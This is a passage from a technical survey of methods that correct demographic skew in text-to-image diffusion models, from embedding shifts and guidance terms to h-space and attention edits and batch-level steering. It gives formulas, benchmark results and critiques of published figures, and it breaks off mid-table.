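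Embedding arithmetic adds almost no time, with an image taking 7.9 seconds instead of 7.8, because the system only looks up a vector and adds it. Its main limit is that it reduces variety within group pictures, because it shifts everyone in the same direction. Since the method leaves T5's vectors unchanged, it also cannot reliably give two people in one scene different genders.

### Removing the directions or adding one

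Removing all group directions gives every image the same neutral embedding, so the starting noise and the network's own skew determine who appears. The operator therefore cannot set a target such as 30% women. Adding a direction drawn from the target distribution lets the operator set one, because the distribution determines how often the system pushes towards each group. It should also produce fewer in-between faces, since each image is pushed towards one group.

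Adding alone doesn't remove the original lean. In the engineer example, suppose the system raises the gender score by 3.5 for half of the images and lowers it by 3.5 for the other half. Nearly all of the first half show men, but the second half splits evenly, so 75% of the engineers are still men. A shift of 7 brings this down to 52%, but a large shift is more likely to damage the rest of the prompt. If the system first removes the original lean by projection, a shift of 3.5 is enough to reach 55%. FairImagen similarly combines projection with noise, although its formulas don't specify how the system picks the group for each image.

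Some prompts, such as "the Pope", justify showing a particular demographic group. Either correction can conflict with these prompts, as a randomly added word can, so the system needs the same separate check for them.

### Optimising the embedding for each image

A fixed shift is too weak for some prompts and too strong for others. Kim, Kim and Baik (2026) introduced Text Embedding Steering (TES) in *Training-Free Debiasing of Diffusion Models via CLIP-Guided Denoising Optimization*. TES instead adjusts the embedding as the model generates each image, using CLIP to check which group is appearing.

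TES first generates a preview from each starting noise, using fewer sampling steps. It uses CLIP to rank the previews from most male to most female, then assigns a female target to the noises whose previews rank in the more female half and a male target to the rest. This should keep the changes to the images small. For race, it fills a quota for each of three groups.

During the full run, the system estimates what the finished image will look like and computes a loss from three terms. The first falls as CLIP scores the image closer to the target description, such as "a female person", than to the opposite one. The second falls as the image fits the original prompt better, and the third penalises large changes to the embedding. The system uses the gradient of this loss to adjust the embedding. It makes a few small updates very early in sampling, then repeats the process between 10% and 50%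 of the way through. Because the feedback comes from the emerging image, TES can counteract some of the skew that the denoising network adds. Chen and colleagues object that corrections to the text alone miss this skew.

Kim and colleagues tested TES on Stable Diffusion 2.1, an older U-Net model, generating 100 images for each of six occupations and repeating the test five times. Their imbalance score (lower is better) fell from 0.85 to 0.26 for gender and from 0.63 to 0.15 for race. LightFair, which retrains the text encoder, scored 0.33 for gender and 0.40 for race. Kim and colleagues also report improvements in "FD", but they define it in one place as a gap between group distributions and in another as a distance between image features, so their values can't safely be compared with the fairness discrepancy in other papers.

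The second stage produces nearly all of the reduction in gender imbalance. In a separate test, it reduced the imbalance from 0.82 to 0.29 on its own, while the first stage alone reduced it only to 0.81 and the two together reduced it to 0.25. Without the term for the original prompt, the CLIP score for fit to the prompt fell from about 30.1 to 28.7. TES has an advantage on this score, however, because it optimises much the same quantity.

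The evidence on image quality is mixed. With the main prompt wording, FID improved from 259 to 226 in the gender test. The reference images came from FairFace, a collection built to be balanced by race and gender, so a more diverse set of portraits could improve the score even if no single picture looked better. With the simpler prompt "a photo of a [occupation]", the paper reports an FID of 304 for corrected images and 275 for uncorrected ones. However, all the uncorrected figures in that test are identical to those reported elsewhere for Stable Diffusion 1.5, which suggests a copying error.

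TES is also slow. An image took 37.3 seconds instead of 3.2 on the same graphics card, so an operator could generate about 12 ordinary images in the same time and filter them. If the filter makes no classification errors, it can produce an equal gender split faster than TES whenever the rarer gender makes up more than about 4% of the ordinary output, because it then needs fewer than 12 images for each one kept. TES also raised peak memory from 3.6 to 9.9 GB.

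## Steering single images during sampling

Classifier-free guidance steers each image towards its prompt by adding a multiple of the difference between two noise estimates. A correction can add another difference that steers the image towards a demographic group. Other corrections change the activations inside the denoising network. Neither approach changes the user's prompt.

### Fair Diffusion

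Friedrich, Brack and colleagues (2023) introduced a correction called Fair Diffusion in *Instructing Text-to-Image Generation Models on Fairness*, an earlier version of their audit of Stable Diffusion 1.5. It uses a lookup table that pairs skewed concepts, such as "firefighter", with descriptions of groups, such as "female person" and "male person". When a prompt contains a listed concept, the system picks one description at random and steers the image towards it and away from the other. The operator sets the odds, so the target can be an even split or another ratio, such as 70 to 30. The system does not correct concepts missing from the table.

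The formula is ordinary guidance with an extra term γ:

ε̃ = ε(x, ∅) + s · [ ε(x, c) − ε(x, ∅) ] + γ

In its simplest form, with e₁ for the description that the system picked, e₂ for the other one and r for the strength of the push,

γ = r · [ ε(x, e₁) − ε(x, ∅) ] − r · [ ε(x, e₂) − ε(x, ∅) ] = r · [ ε(x, e₁) − ε(x, e₂) ]

The null-prompt estimates cancel, leaving the difference between the network's estimates for "female person" and "male person" at that step. Anything the two descriptions share, such as the presence of a person, also cancels. The method requires two more noise estimates per step. Chen and colleagues measured an extra 6 seconds per image when they ran Fair Diffusion on Stable Diffusion 3.

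Each description has its own strength and direction. Fair Diffusion takes the rest of its method from Semantic Guidance (SEGA), an image-editing technique. SEGA also has a warm-up setting that delays the push until after the first few steps, and a threshold that limits the push to the parts of the latent where the description makes the most difference. A later start preserves more of the original layout but leaves fewer steps to change the person.

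Friedrich and colleagues argue that this is better than inserting a word into the prompt, because the system doesn't have to find the right place for it and because rewording often changes the whole composition. Their side-by-side examples, made from the same seeds, largely keep the pose and background.

They tested the method on the roughly 150 occupations from their audit. They regenerated more than 37,000 portraits from the original seeds, steering each toward a woman or a man with equal probability, and counted an occupation as balanced if women made up 46% to 54% of its portraits. All six occupations they show individually fell within this range. So did the median share of women for occupations that had mostly shown women in the training data, and the median for the other occupations.

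A median inside the band does not show that individual occupations fall inside it, since half could lie well above the band and the other half well below. Friedrich and colleagues mention that some variation remained, but not how many occupations missed the band. Some misses are unavoidable when each image's gender is drawn independently. With 250 images per occupation, even a correction that always produced the gender it had drawn would miss the band about one time in five. Corrections that steer a whole batch together can avoid these chance misses.

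The method failed for the occupation "dishwasher" because Stable Diffusion often drew the machine, leaving little for a push towards "female person" to change. Instructions for non-binary people gave fragile results, which Friedrich and colleagues attribute to the model having learned gender only in binary terms. Other wordings for men and women also worked less well than "male person" and "female person", but the gender classifier had trouble with some of the resulting faces, so part of the difference may be measurement error. Asking for "homosexual" or "gay" couples mostly produced two men, and pictures of two women required the word "lesbian", because the method can only steer towards what the network already draws for a description.

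### DeCoDi

DeCoDi, the correction that Kupssinskü and colleagues tested on nurses, firefighters and CEOs, has no random draw. It uses a single description, of the overrepresented group, and pushes every image away from it:

ε̃ = ε(x, ∅) + s · [ ε(x, c) − ε(x, ∅) − γ ]

γ = r · [ ε(x, b) − ε(x, ∅) ] + m · v

Here b is the embedding of the unwanted description, r is the strength of the push, v is a running average of the earlier pushes, and m is the weight of that average. Because γ is inside the bracket, the guidance scale s multiplies it too, so raising s to improve the fit to the prompt also strengthens the correction. Kupssinskü and colleagues used s = 7.5 and m = 0.5, and started the push after a warm-up of 7 steps.

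This design has no mechanism to stop the steering at parity. The table shows the shares according to two human raters, who labelled 200 images of each occupation before correction and 200 after.

| Occupation | Group | Original | With DeCoDi |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nurse (corrected for gender) | Women | 99.5% | 13.0% |
| | Young | 71.8% | 9.8% |
| Firefighter (corrected for race) | White | 88.5% | 11.3% |
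| | Asian | 0% | 0.8% |
| | Young | 68.5% | 26.5% |
| CEO (corrected for age) | Elderly | 55.8% | 0.5% |
| | Young | 1.3% | 87.5% |
| | White | 94.0% | 52.8% |

All three corrections overshot and changed attributes they were supposed to leave alone. Kupssinskü and colleagues suspect entanglement inside the model, but the descriptions probably contributed too. GPT-4o wrote them as long lists of traits. The list for nurses includes "young female", so steering away from it means steering away from youth as well as from women. The list for white firefighters includes "pale skin" and "straight hair", which could explain why Black and Indian firefighters replaced the white ones while Asian firefighters stayed almost absent. The list for CEOs includes both "middle-aged" and "elderly", so steering away from it left only the young.

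An operator could repair the overshoot for nurses by correcting only 57% of the images, so that half of all the nurses would be women. This would in effect bring back the random draw. It would not help with the firefighters, because Asian people make up less than 1% of both the corrected and the uncorrected images and would make up less than 1% of any mixture of the two.

### Directions in h-space

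Describing an attribute in words also introduces whatever else the text encoder associates with those words. One alternative is to find the attribute's direction in the diffusion network's activations. *Self-Discovering Interpretable Diffusion Latent Directions for Responsible Text-to-Image Generation* (Li, Shen and colleagues, 2023) does this in h-space, the activations at the U-Net's narrowest layer.

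To learn a vector for women, Li and colleagues pair images of women with the prompt "a person". They leave the network's weights unchanged, add one adjustable vector to its h-space activations, and optimise that vector until the network reconstructs the images as accurately as possible. Because the prompt specifies a person but not their gender, the vector comes to encode mainly gender. The method uses no attribute classifier. At sampling time, the system adds the stored vector for the chosen group.

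The method reduces the skew but doesn't eliminate it. When the developers of a rival method later tested it on Stable Diffusion 2.1, it lowered the fairness discrepancy for gender from 0.424 to 0.177, which corresponds to a shift from about an 80/20 split to about 63/37.

A vector found this way can also contain anything else that the images have in common and the prompt omits, such as long hair or make-up. DiffLens, another h-space method that Chen and colleagues describe briefly, uses a sparse autoencoder, an additional network that rewrites the activations as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. Its developers train the autoencoder beforehand and look for the features that carry an attribute such as gender. During sampling, the system strengthens or weakens those features, leaves the others unchanged and converts the result back into activations. How well this separates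 gender from hair length, for example, depends on whether the dictionary has separate features for them.

### Edits to attention

At position i in the image, the output of a U-Net's cross-attention layer is

oᵢ = Σ Aᵢⱼ · vⱼ

where vⱼ is the value vector of token j, computed from the prompt embedding, and Aᵢⱼ is the weight that position i gives to that token. A correction can change the weights, the values or the matrices that produce them.

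Entanglement-free attention, which Park and colleagues published in 2025, is designed to change the person in an image while keeping the rest of the picture the same. They train small predictors for the cross-attention layers, using masks to penalise changes outside the intended region. At sampling time, the predictors adjust the attention to change the person, leaving the background mostly intact. Thirugnana Sambandham and Schön point out that the method still applies a single correction to everyone in the scene.

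Lee and Kim (2026), in *DebFilter*, change the value vectors and need no training. Their starting point is a pair of prompts, such as "a person who works as a doctor" and a version that names a woman. They run both and ask which value vector for the token "doctor" would make the first prompt's attention output match the second's. Let rᵢ be the output they want at position i minus the contributions of all the other tokens. Least squares then gives

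v = Σ Aᵢ · rᵢ / Σ Aᵢ²

where Aᵢ is the weight of position i on "doctor". They solve this in all 16 cross-attention layers during the first two sampling steps, then look for the single change to the token's embedding that comes closest to all these solutions. Averaging this change over CEOs, firefighters and drivers gives a fixed offset. For a new prompt, the system adds the offset to the token for the person at every step, or subtracts it to move from female to male.

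The stored offset resembles the one in embedding arithmetic, which subtracts one text embedding from another. Lee and Kim instead derive theirs from what the denoising network does with the embedding, and they apply it to one token.

The method was tested on occupations outside the three used for the offset. Stable Diffusion 2.1 generated 120 images for each occupation, and CLIP classified gender. The share of images showing the more common gender fell from 94% to 53% for engineers and from 98% to 53% for nurses. It fell less for makeup artists, from 100% to 69%, and rose for hairdressers, from 66% to 71%.

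The result for doctors shows a pitfall of pushing in only one direction. Lee and Kim aimed to change half of the male doctors into women and managed 53%. But only 81% of the doctors were men to begin with, so changing 53% of them left about 38% men, and the images now leaned towards women. If a share p of the original images shows men, the fraction of those men to change is

(p − ½) / p

which is 38% for doctors. The operator therefore has to measure the raw share for each occupation. Adding the offset for a random half of all images and subtracting it for the other half would avoid this, provided that the offset is strong enough to determine the gender each time.

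Lee and Kim also report that the CLIP score, which measures how well an image fits its prompt, stayed about the same, at 28.7 before the correction and 28.8 after. But for the images whose gender they had changed, they used a prompt that named the new gender, which tends to raise the score. They demonstrate the age correction only with examples, in which the clothes changed along with the skin and hair.

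### Two methods called FairGen

Jiang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *FairGen*, also act on the cross-attention layers, but they train a small adapter for each group. Their method is unrelated to the 2025 *FairGen*, whose subtitle refers to adaptive latent guidance. The 2024 method appears to be the one called DebiasDiff elsewhere in the literature, since the paper's conclusion and the title of its supplement still use that name.

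An adapter consists of two vectors, p and q, for each layer. It changes the layer's output from W·x to

W·x + (q · x) · p

where W is the layer's original matrix and q · x is a single number. Jiang, Li and colleagues train the adapter without any images from outside the model. The target for the adapted network's noise estimate is

ε(x, g) + η · [ ε(x, d) − ε(x, g) ]

where g is a prompt such as "CEO", or an empty one, and d names the demographic group. They set η = 1, at which the estimate for g cancels and the target is simply the original network's estimate for d. Training takes 1,000 iterations. For each image, the system then draws a group from the target distribution and switches on its adapter. To correct gender and race together, they add a penalty that keeps the adapters from overlapping, without which the discrepancy was about three times as large.

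In the published results, which cover 100 occupations with 100 images each, the fairness discrepancy fell from 0.424 to 0.003 for gender and from 0.384 to 0.095 for race. The gender figure is too low to be an average over occupations. With 100 images per occupation, even a perfectly fair random draw would give an average discrepancy of about 0.056 by chance. A value of 0.003 makes sense if all 10,000 images were pooled, which lets opposite skews cancel. The published examples for single occupations look balanced, with 7 men and 8 women among both the CEOs and the nurses, but 15 images per occupation are too few to show whether the method balances each occupation.

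Jiang, Li and colleagues also report that adapters trained on Stable Diffusion 2.1 work almost as well in versions 1.4 and 1.5. This is surprising, because those versions use shorter text vectors (768 numbers instead of 1,024). An adapter for a matrix that processes these vectors would not fit without conversion, and the paper does not describe one.

### FairFlow and diffusion transformers

Most of these methods rely on parts that only a U-Net has, such as h-space. A diffusion transformer's joint attention also updates the text vectors at each layer, so an offset that suits the text encoder's output may not suit later layers. Thirugnana Sambandham and Schön adapted Li and colleagues' directions to two transformers and found that they did not reduce racial skew. The largest racial group's share of the people depicted rose from 81% to 85% in FLUX.1-dev and from 71% to 72% in Stable Diffusion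 3.5 Large.

Corrections that only combine noise estimates depend less on the model's architecture, but they can lower image quality. When Chen and colleagues applied Fair Diffusion to Stable Diffusion 3, it balanced gender well but cut the MUSIQ quality score from 0.749 to 0.484.

FairFlow adds vectors to the few layers where a prior search found the most demographic influence. In FLUX.1-dev, these layers have different roles. Layer 2 shapes the overall layout, image patches take in the most information from a demographic word at layer 18, and the network spreads this information across the whole picture around layer 54.

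Chen and colleagues learn one vector per attribute and layer from pairs of prompts that name the same occupation but different groups. For each pair, they run the network with the original prompt, with the target prompt, and with the original prompt plus the vectors. They then adjust the vectors to reduce a loss with three terms. The most heavily weighted term is the distance between the steered and target activations at the chosen layers. The second compares the network's final outputs, and the third penalises long vectors, because without this penalty the vectors would also encode differences in lighting and background.

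At sampling time, the system computes

h′ = h + α · v

for each image patch, where h is the patch's activation vector, v the learned vector and α the strength. It then rescales h′ to the length of h, so that the push changes the direction of the activations but not their size. It does this only in the first 30% of the run, when the network settles high-level features, and leaves the text tokens alone. In Stable Diffusion 3, which uses guidance, the vectors go into the estimates with and without the prompt. If they went only into the estimate with the prompt, the guidance scale would multiply their effect.

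Chen and colleagues tested FairFlow on 100 occupations that they had not used to learn the vectors, with six images per occupation. The table gives normalized scores, where 1 means equal shares.

| Attribute | FLUX.1-dev | Stable Diffusion 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Gender | 0.084 → 0.600 | 0.113 → 0.597 |
| Race | 0.164 → 0.489 | 0.176 → 0.656 |
| Gender and race combined | 0.135 → 0.556 | 0.156 → 0.494 |

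These scores are probably averages over prompts. With six images per prompt, even a generator that chose each person's gender by a fair coin toss would average only 0.69.

Correcting a single attribute lowered the CLIP and MUSIQ scores by less than 2% each, but correcting gender and race together on Stable Diffusion 3 lowered MUSIQ by 11%. The correction took 0.056 seconds per image in that model, about a hundredth of the time that Fair Diffusion added.

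Chen and colleagues also tested two parts of the design in Stable Diffusion 3 and found that the optimisation mattered more than the choice of layers. When they skipped the optimisation and used the raw difference between the two prompts' activations, the gender score was 0.090, no better than without correction. Vectors at randomly chosen layers scored 0.430, against 0.597 at the selected layers, so an operator who cannot repeat the layer search for a new model might still get much of the benefit.

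FairFlow also reversed the drift of a neutral prompt's text features towards the stereotyped group, although it does not modify the text side directly. This supports Chen and colleagues' view that the partly generated image shifts the text features back towards the stereotype, and it helps explain why correcting only the prompt embedding is sometimes not enough in these models.

### Pictures of several people

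FairFlow adds the same vector to every patch, and Fair Diffusion computes its push from one description for the whole image. Both therefore push everyone in a group picture in the same direction, as embedding arithmetic does.

Tests on portraits miss this problem, and can also miss skews that appear only when an image shows more than one person. In work that Thirugnana Sambandham and Schön cite, Wan and Chang asked DALL·E 3 for pairs of people with contrasting roles. More than 74% of the images followed gender stereotypes about occupations, even where the model went against the stereotype when it drew one person alone.

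DebFilter is a partial solution because it acts on single tokens. For "a doctor and a nurse", Lee and Kim added the offset to "doctor" and subtracted it from "nurse", and in their examples the two people swap genders while the scene stays the same. But this requires a separate word for each person, and "three engineers" has one token for all three.

Spatially gated steering, Thirugnana Sambandham and Schön's own method for group pictures, assigns demographic groups to figures in the image instead of words in the prompt. In FLUX.1-dev, with 21 sampling steps, the first few steps run normally. At step 4, the system reads the self-attention maps, which record how strongly each image patch draws on every other patch. Patches that belong to the same person tend to draw on one another, so a small extra network, trained on 1,440 generated group pictures, can convert the maps into a rough mask for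 each person. The system then samples one of eight combinations of race and gender for each person.

From step 4 to step 10, it makes one ordinary estimate u and one further estimate uᵢ for each person i, with that person's group direction added to the prompt embedding. It combines them as

u′ = u + λ · Σ Mᵢ · ( uᵢ − u )

where the mask Mᵢ is 1 on person i and 0 elsewhere, and λ is a strength, set to 4. The directions are those of embedding arithmetic, but each one now affects only one figure. (FLUX estimates a velocity from noise to image instead of the noise itself, which makes no difference to the arithmetic.) After step 10, sampling continues as usual.

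Starting at step 4 is a compromise. Starting at step 2 damaged the background because the figures were still too vague to separate. Starting at step 6 left too little time to change them, and only 48% of the faces matched their assigned race, compared with 71% when starting at step 4.

The main test used 30 occupations and pictures of two to four people, 4,500 for each model.

| | FLUX.1-dev, before | FLUX.1-dev, after | SD 3.5 Large, before | SD 3.5 Large, after |
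|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variety within an image (0 to 1) | 0.52 | 0.79 | 0.55 | 0.83 |
| Share of the more common gender | 80% | 75% | 68% | 62% |
| Racial imbalance (0 is balanced) | 0.75 | 0.30 | 0.62 | 0.31 |

The variety within images is close to the maximum for this design. The system draws each person's group independently, so two people sometimes get the same group, and even flawless steering would average about 0.85.

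Balance across the whole collection improved less. In FLUX.1-dev, three quarters of the people still had the same perceived gender. The racial score depends only on the group furthest from 25%, so a value of 0.30 could mean that this group makes up 47% of the people or 3%. Embedding arithmetic did much better on this score, at 0.08 in FLUX.1-dev and 0.07 in the other model, but it reduced variety within each image.

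Steering also becomes less reliable as the group grows. In a separate test on FLUX.1-dev, the perceived race matched the assigned one for 84% of people in pairs, 72% in groups of three and 64% in groups of four. Part of this decline is due to the quality of the masks. When Thirugnana Sambandham and Schön used masks from a much stronger segmentation model, the match rate rose to 70% for groups of four but did not improve for groups of two or three.

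Raters judged the steered image more diverse than the uncorrected one in 89% of comparisons, and were about evenly divided on which fitted the prompt better. Steering takes longer when the image contains more people, because each person adds six passes through the network. An image took 7.8 seconds without correction, 12.3 seconds with correction for two people, and 16.8 seconds for four.

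## Steering a batch towards fixed proportions

Most corrections that steer a single image choose its group before sampling starts, usually at random, and ignore the starting noise. They are just as likely to steer towards a man when the noise would have produced an unmistakably female face as when it would have produced an ambiguous one. A system that generates many images together can instead fix how many should show each group, then change whichever images are easiest to change.

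### Why a preset group distorts some faces

Parihar and colleagues tested how much the starting point affects steering, using a face generator trained on CelebA-HQ. They sorted female faces into four equal groups by distance from a gender classifier's boundary between women and men, then steered them towards "male" during sampling. The two groups nearest the boundary became convincing male faces. The other two came out distorted and had worse FID against photos of men.

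Timing explains much of this. Early in sampling the image is mostly noise, and a classifier can hardly tell which way to push it. By the time the classifier can, some facial features have already formed. The generator also works against a late change. Tiwary, Verma and Prathosh (2026), in *Debiasing Diffusion Models via Score Guidance*, describe the direction in which an uncorrected sampler moves an image x as a weighted average over the groups:

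d(x) = Σ P(a | x) · d(x | a)

Here d(x | a) is the direction the sampler would take if it could draw only group a. Its weight is P(a | x), the probability of group a given the current image. Tiwary and colleagues write the weights as the groups' overall shares, which is accurate only while x is nearly pure noise. Once a face looks female, nearly all the weight is on "woman", so a push towards "man" has to overcome the generator's tendency to keep drawing a woman.

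Suppose six faces are partway through sampling, and the system scores each from −1 (clearly male) to 1 (clearly female). The target is three women and three men. To reach it with the least change, the system ranks the faces by score, leaves the top three as women and pushes the other three towards "man".

| Face | Gender score | Assigned group | Distance to the boundary at 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | Woman | Already there |
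| B | 0.7 | Woman | Already there |
| C | 0.6 | Woman | Already there |
| D | 0.3 | Man | 0.3 |
| E | 0.1 | Man | 0.1 |
| F | −0.4 | Man | Already there |

Only D and E have to change, and their scores have to move by 0.4 in total. If a system picks the three men at random, only one of the 20 possible trios is D, E and F, and half of them include face A, which would then have to become a man. Averaged over all 20, three faces have to change gender and the scores have to move by 1.5.

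### Balancing Act

Balancing Act, which Parihar and colleagues built on this idea, must estimate the batch's group shares while the images are still noisy. It uses one linear layer per sampling step to turn each image's h-space activations into a probability for each group.

Parihar and colleagues trained these layers on 2,000 CelebA-HQ photos, half from each group. They used CLIP to label gender and race, and took the eyeglasses labels from the dataset. They ran the sampler backwards to turn each photo into noise and recorded the activations along the way. Training for one attribute took about eight minutes on one graphics card, and even 500 photos were enough for over 90% accuracy at most steps.

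During sampling, the system averages the predicted probabilities over the N images of the batch. With pᵢ for the probability that image i shows a woman, the estimated share of women is

p̂ = (1/N) · Σ pᵢ

The loss is a chi-square distance between the estimated and target shares. In its usual form, with two groups and an equal target, this is L = 4 · (p̂ − ½)². The system then adjusts each image's activations hᵢ against the gradient of the loss, with a strength γ:

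hᵢ ← hᵢ − γ · ∂L/∂hᵢ

Because the predictor is linear, the gradient is easy to work out:

∂L/∂hᵢ = (8/N) · (p̂ − ½) · pᵢ (1 − pᵢ) · w

where w is the direction in h-space that the predictor reads as female. The factor (p̂ − ½) is the same for every image. It sets the direction of the push and fades as the batch approaches the target. The factor pᵢ (1 − pᵢ) differs between images and is largest when the predictor is undecided. A face rated 50% likely to be a woman gets about 25 times the push of one rated 99%, so the method favours easy changes without ever ranking the faces. Jeffrey guidance has a similar property, but it treats each image on its own.

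Because the loss depends only on the average probability, faces that look halfway between the groups can also satisfy it.

Parihar and colleagues generated 10,000 faces per method and attribute. Their preset method used the same predictor but assigned each image to a group in advance. The table gives the FD and FID for each.

| Attribute | FD, uncorrected | FD, preset | FD, batch | FID, uncorrected | FID, preset | FID, batch |
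|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 0.178 | 0.113 | 0.049 | 54.6 | 51.5 | 50.3 |
| Race (Black or white) | 0.334 | 0.184 | 0.113 | 60.0 | 56.5 | 52.4 |
| Eyeglasses | 0.251 | 0.118 | 0.014 | 75.2 | 57.6 | 51.8 |

For gender, these FDs correspond to splits of about 63 to 37 without correction, 58 to 42 with preset groups and 53 to 47 with batch steering. Batch steering was clearly better at reaching the target, but the evidence that it also produces better pictures is weaker. The reference photos were balanced on the attribute, which by itself favours the corrected sets on FID. Another method in the same test, which shifts h-space by a fixed amount, had the best gender scores, with an FD of 0.001 and an FID of 37.4, yet Parihar and colleagues found visible artefacts in its faces. Their side-by-side examples and the experiment with the four groups of faces support the claim about quality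 better than the FIDs do.

On a text-to-image model, batch steering lost nearly all of its advantage over preset groups. On Stable Diffusion 1.5, the gender FD for "a photo of a doctor" fell from 0.355 to 0.015 with batch steering and to 0.021 with preset groups. For firefighters, it fell from 0.235 to 0.093 and 0.097, respectively. The predictor from CelebA-HQ did not work on this model, so Parihar and colleagues trained a new one on 10,000 images generated by Stable Diffusion.

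A further test on faces used a target for each combination of attributes. With four combinations of gender and race, FD fell from 0.684 to 0.224, compared with 0.436 for preset groups. Adding eyeglasses made eight combinations, and FD fell only from 0.768 to 0.408. An FD of 0.408 could mean that one combination still makes up half of the faces.

Batch steering needs a reasonably large batch. The gender FD was 0.108 with two images, hardly better than with preset groups. It fell to 0.073 with eight images, 0.049 with 50 and 0.046 with 100, but batches larger than 100 brought no steady gain. Small batches also require changing more faces. If 63% of the uncorrected faces are women and each pair must contain one woman and one man, one face has to change whenever both have the same gender, so 27% of all faces change. In a large batch, only 13% have to change. These extra changes may be why FID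 was about 60 with batches of two but between 50 and 52 with every larger size.

### Debias Anything

Balancing Act needs labelled images and a new predictor for every attribute, whereas Debias Anything, the method of d'Audiffret and colleagues, needs one sentence per group. Debias Anything relies on SigLIP 2, which, like CLIP, places images and sentences in the same space.

SigLIP 2 was trained on clean images, so it cannot reliably encode a half-finished one. Many guidance methods instead give it the sampler's estimate of the finished image, but early in sampling that estimate is the same blurry average of possible images that weakens Jeffrey guidance. D'Audiffret and colleagues train an adapter, a small network that takes the h-space activations and predicts the vector SigLIP 2 would give the finished image. They add noise to clean images, run them through the unchanged generator, and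 adjust the adapter until its output points in the same direction as SigLIP 2's vector for the clean image. In effect, the adapter averages the vectors of the possible images instead of computing a single vector from their blurry average.

Training the adapter requires no attribute labels, and the same adapter works for every attribute. Training took 4.2 hours on one graphics card for the CelebA-HQ generator. For Stable Diffusion 1.5, it took 11 hours, plus about 6 hours to generate the training images.

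The difference between the two ways of reading a noisy image matters most for rare attributes. On a small generator of 64×64 faces, d'Audiffret and colleagues tried to balance eyeglasses, which started at an FD of 0.614. At the highest strength they tested, steering through the adapter lowered the FD to 0.156, a split of about 61 to 39, while steering from the blurry estimate lowered it only to 0.489. Both methods worked for gender, which was nearly balanced to begin with.

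To score gender, the system subtracts SigLIP 2's vector for "a photo of a man" from its vector for "a photo of a woman" and scales the difference to length 1. If Δ is the result and mᵢ is the adapter's output for image i, the gender score is

aᵢ = mᵢ · Δ

For an attribute with more than two groups, the system compares each group's sentence with a neutral one such as "a photo of a person", so every image gets one score per group.

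Next the system assigns images to groups. Each group has a quota, and the Hungarian algorithm, a standard method for matching problems, finds the assignment with the highest total score that fills every quota exactly. With two groups this is the same as ranking the images and cutting the list, as in the example of six faces. The system then moves the estimate of each finished image, x̂ᵢ, towards its assigned group:

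x̂ᵢ ← x̂ᵢ + w · σ² · sᵢ · ∇aᵢ

where σ is the current noise level, w the strength, and sᵢ is +1 for images assigned to "woman" and −1 for those assigned to "man". The gradient ∇aᵢ is the change to the noisy image that raises its score fastest.

The system repeats the assignment at every step. If face C in the example falls to 0.2 while D rises to 0.4, they swap places, and the system stops pushing D towards "man". This corrects mistakes made in the early steps, when the scores are least reliable. Unlike Balancing Act, which pushes a whole batch in one direction, the system can push A towards "woman" and F towards "man" in the same batch.

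Such a push continues after a face has clearly reached its group, and it can make the faces more alike. In one set of six portraits, three women turned into men as intended, but every face now looked straight at the camera. D'Audiffret and colleagues therefore add a diversity term. The system adds noise to its estimate of the finished image, denoises it again, and compares the adapter's outputs before and after. This barely changes a typical face but makes an unusual one more typical. The diversity term rewards a larger difference between the two outputs, which moves faces away from the typical ones. With this term, one woman in the set looked older, and one man turned his head and gained a moustache.

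D'Audiffret and colleagues then ran Debias Anything and two rival methods on the CelebA-HQ generator, with 10,000 images each. They tried a gentle strength, chosen to match Balancing Act's group shares, and a strong one. The table shows their FDs converted into the share of the more common group. These figures come from counted labels, so they can't be compared with those Parihar and colleagues report.

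| Method | Gender share | FID | Race share | FID | Eyeglasses share | FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected | 68% | 54.9 | 93% | 62.8 | 97% | 73.9 |
| Balancing Act | 53% | 50.1 | 63% | 52.0 | 63% | 50.5 |
| Score Guidance | 50% | 64.7 | 51% | 65.4 | 55% | 66.8 |
| Debias Anything, gentle, with diversity term | 54% | 48.7 | 60% | 52.7 | 63% | 45.2 |
| Debias Anything, strong, with diversity term | 51% | 50.0 | 51% | 58.0 | 55% | 59.8 |

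At the gentle setting, Debias Anything did about as well as Balancing Act without any labels. The strong setting came close to equal shares on all three attributes, but it worsened FID by 5 points for race and by nearly 15 for eyeglasses. The diversity term made little difference. It lowered FID for gender by 2 points at the gentle setting and by 0.7 at the strong one, and hardly changed it for eyeglasses. D'Audiffret and colleagues used one random seed per setting, so differences this small may be due to chance.

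Balancing Act's result for eyeglasses looks much worse here than in its own paper, where an FD of 0.014 implied an almost even split. Averaging probabilities may again have hidden part of the skew, especially since the loss uses the same average, and faces with half-formed glasses would produce both a low loss and a low FD.

An operator can also name attributes that no dataset has labels for. D'Audiffret and colleagues steered the CelebA-HQ generator towards red hair, and the small generator towards "dark-skinned female with sunglasses". All eight sample faces in the sunglasses test fitted the description. When they computed the push from the blurry estimate instead, only some did, even with more than twice as many sampling steps. These examples steered every image towards one description, so they do not show how well the method would hold such a group at, say, 10% of a batch.

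### How much supervision each method needs

Score Guidance, from Tiwary and colleagues, requires no training. At a chosen step, it uses CLIP to compare an estimate of each finished image with a sentence such as "a female person". If the target is 50% women, it labels the best-matching half of the batch as women and the rest as men. Over the next several steps, it adjusts each image's h-space activations to raise the image's CLIP similarity to the sentence for its assigned gender.

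The tags are permanent, so an image that CLIP misclassifies early on keeps the wrong tag. To balance two linked attributes, such as gender and profession, Tiwary and colleagues tag the images in a batch for one attribute and then the other, so that every combination fills its quota. They then push each image towards its two assigned groups in alternation.

Another version uses example images instead of sentences. D'Audiffret and colleagues used this version for their comparison, with eight examples per group, because it is the stronger of the two. It came closest to equal shares for gender, but its FID for gender was about 10 points worse than with no correction. Their results may understate how well the method works. They tested all three attributes with settings that its developers had chosen for gender, and their numbers differed from the published ones, which they attribute to a different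 set of reference photos.

With SelfDebias, the operator does not even have to name an attribute. In *Fully Unsupervised Self-debiasing of Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, Korada, Lolla and Biswas generate 2,000 images for a prompt and train a small network to map the images' h-space activations to CLIP's image vectors. An algorithm then sorts the results into clusters of similar images and splits the larger clusters. During sampling, the system estimates the share of the batch in each cluster and adjusts the activations to move each share towards its target, much as Balancing Act does for labelled groups.

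SelfDebias can find skews nobody thought to look for, including in pictures without people. Korada and colleagues give bags and peaceful scenery as examples. However, the operator cannot choose the target shares. A cluster's weight is 1/(d + 1), where d is the number of splits the algorithm made to reach it. Suppose women form one unsplit cluster, with weight 1, while men are split once into three clusters with weight ½ each. The target is then 40% women and 60% men, only because of how the algorithm divided the pictures. A group that never appears in the 2,000 images also cannot form a cluster, so the method does not steer the output towards including it.

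| Method | What the operator supplies | What needs training | Who sets the shares |
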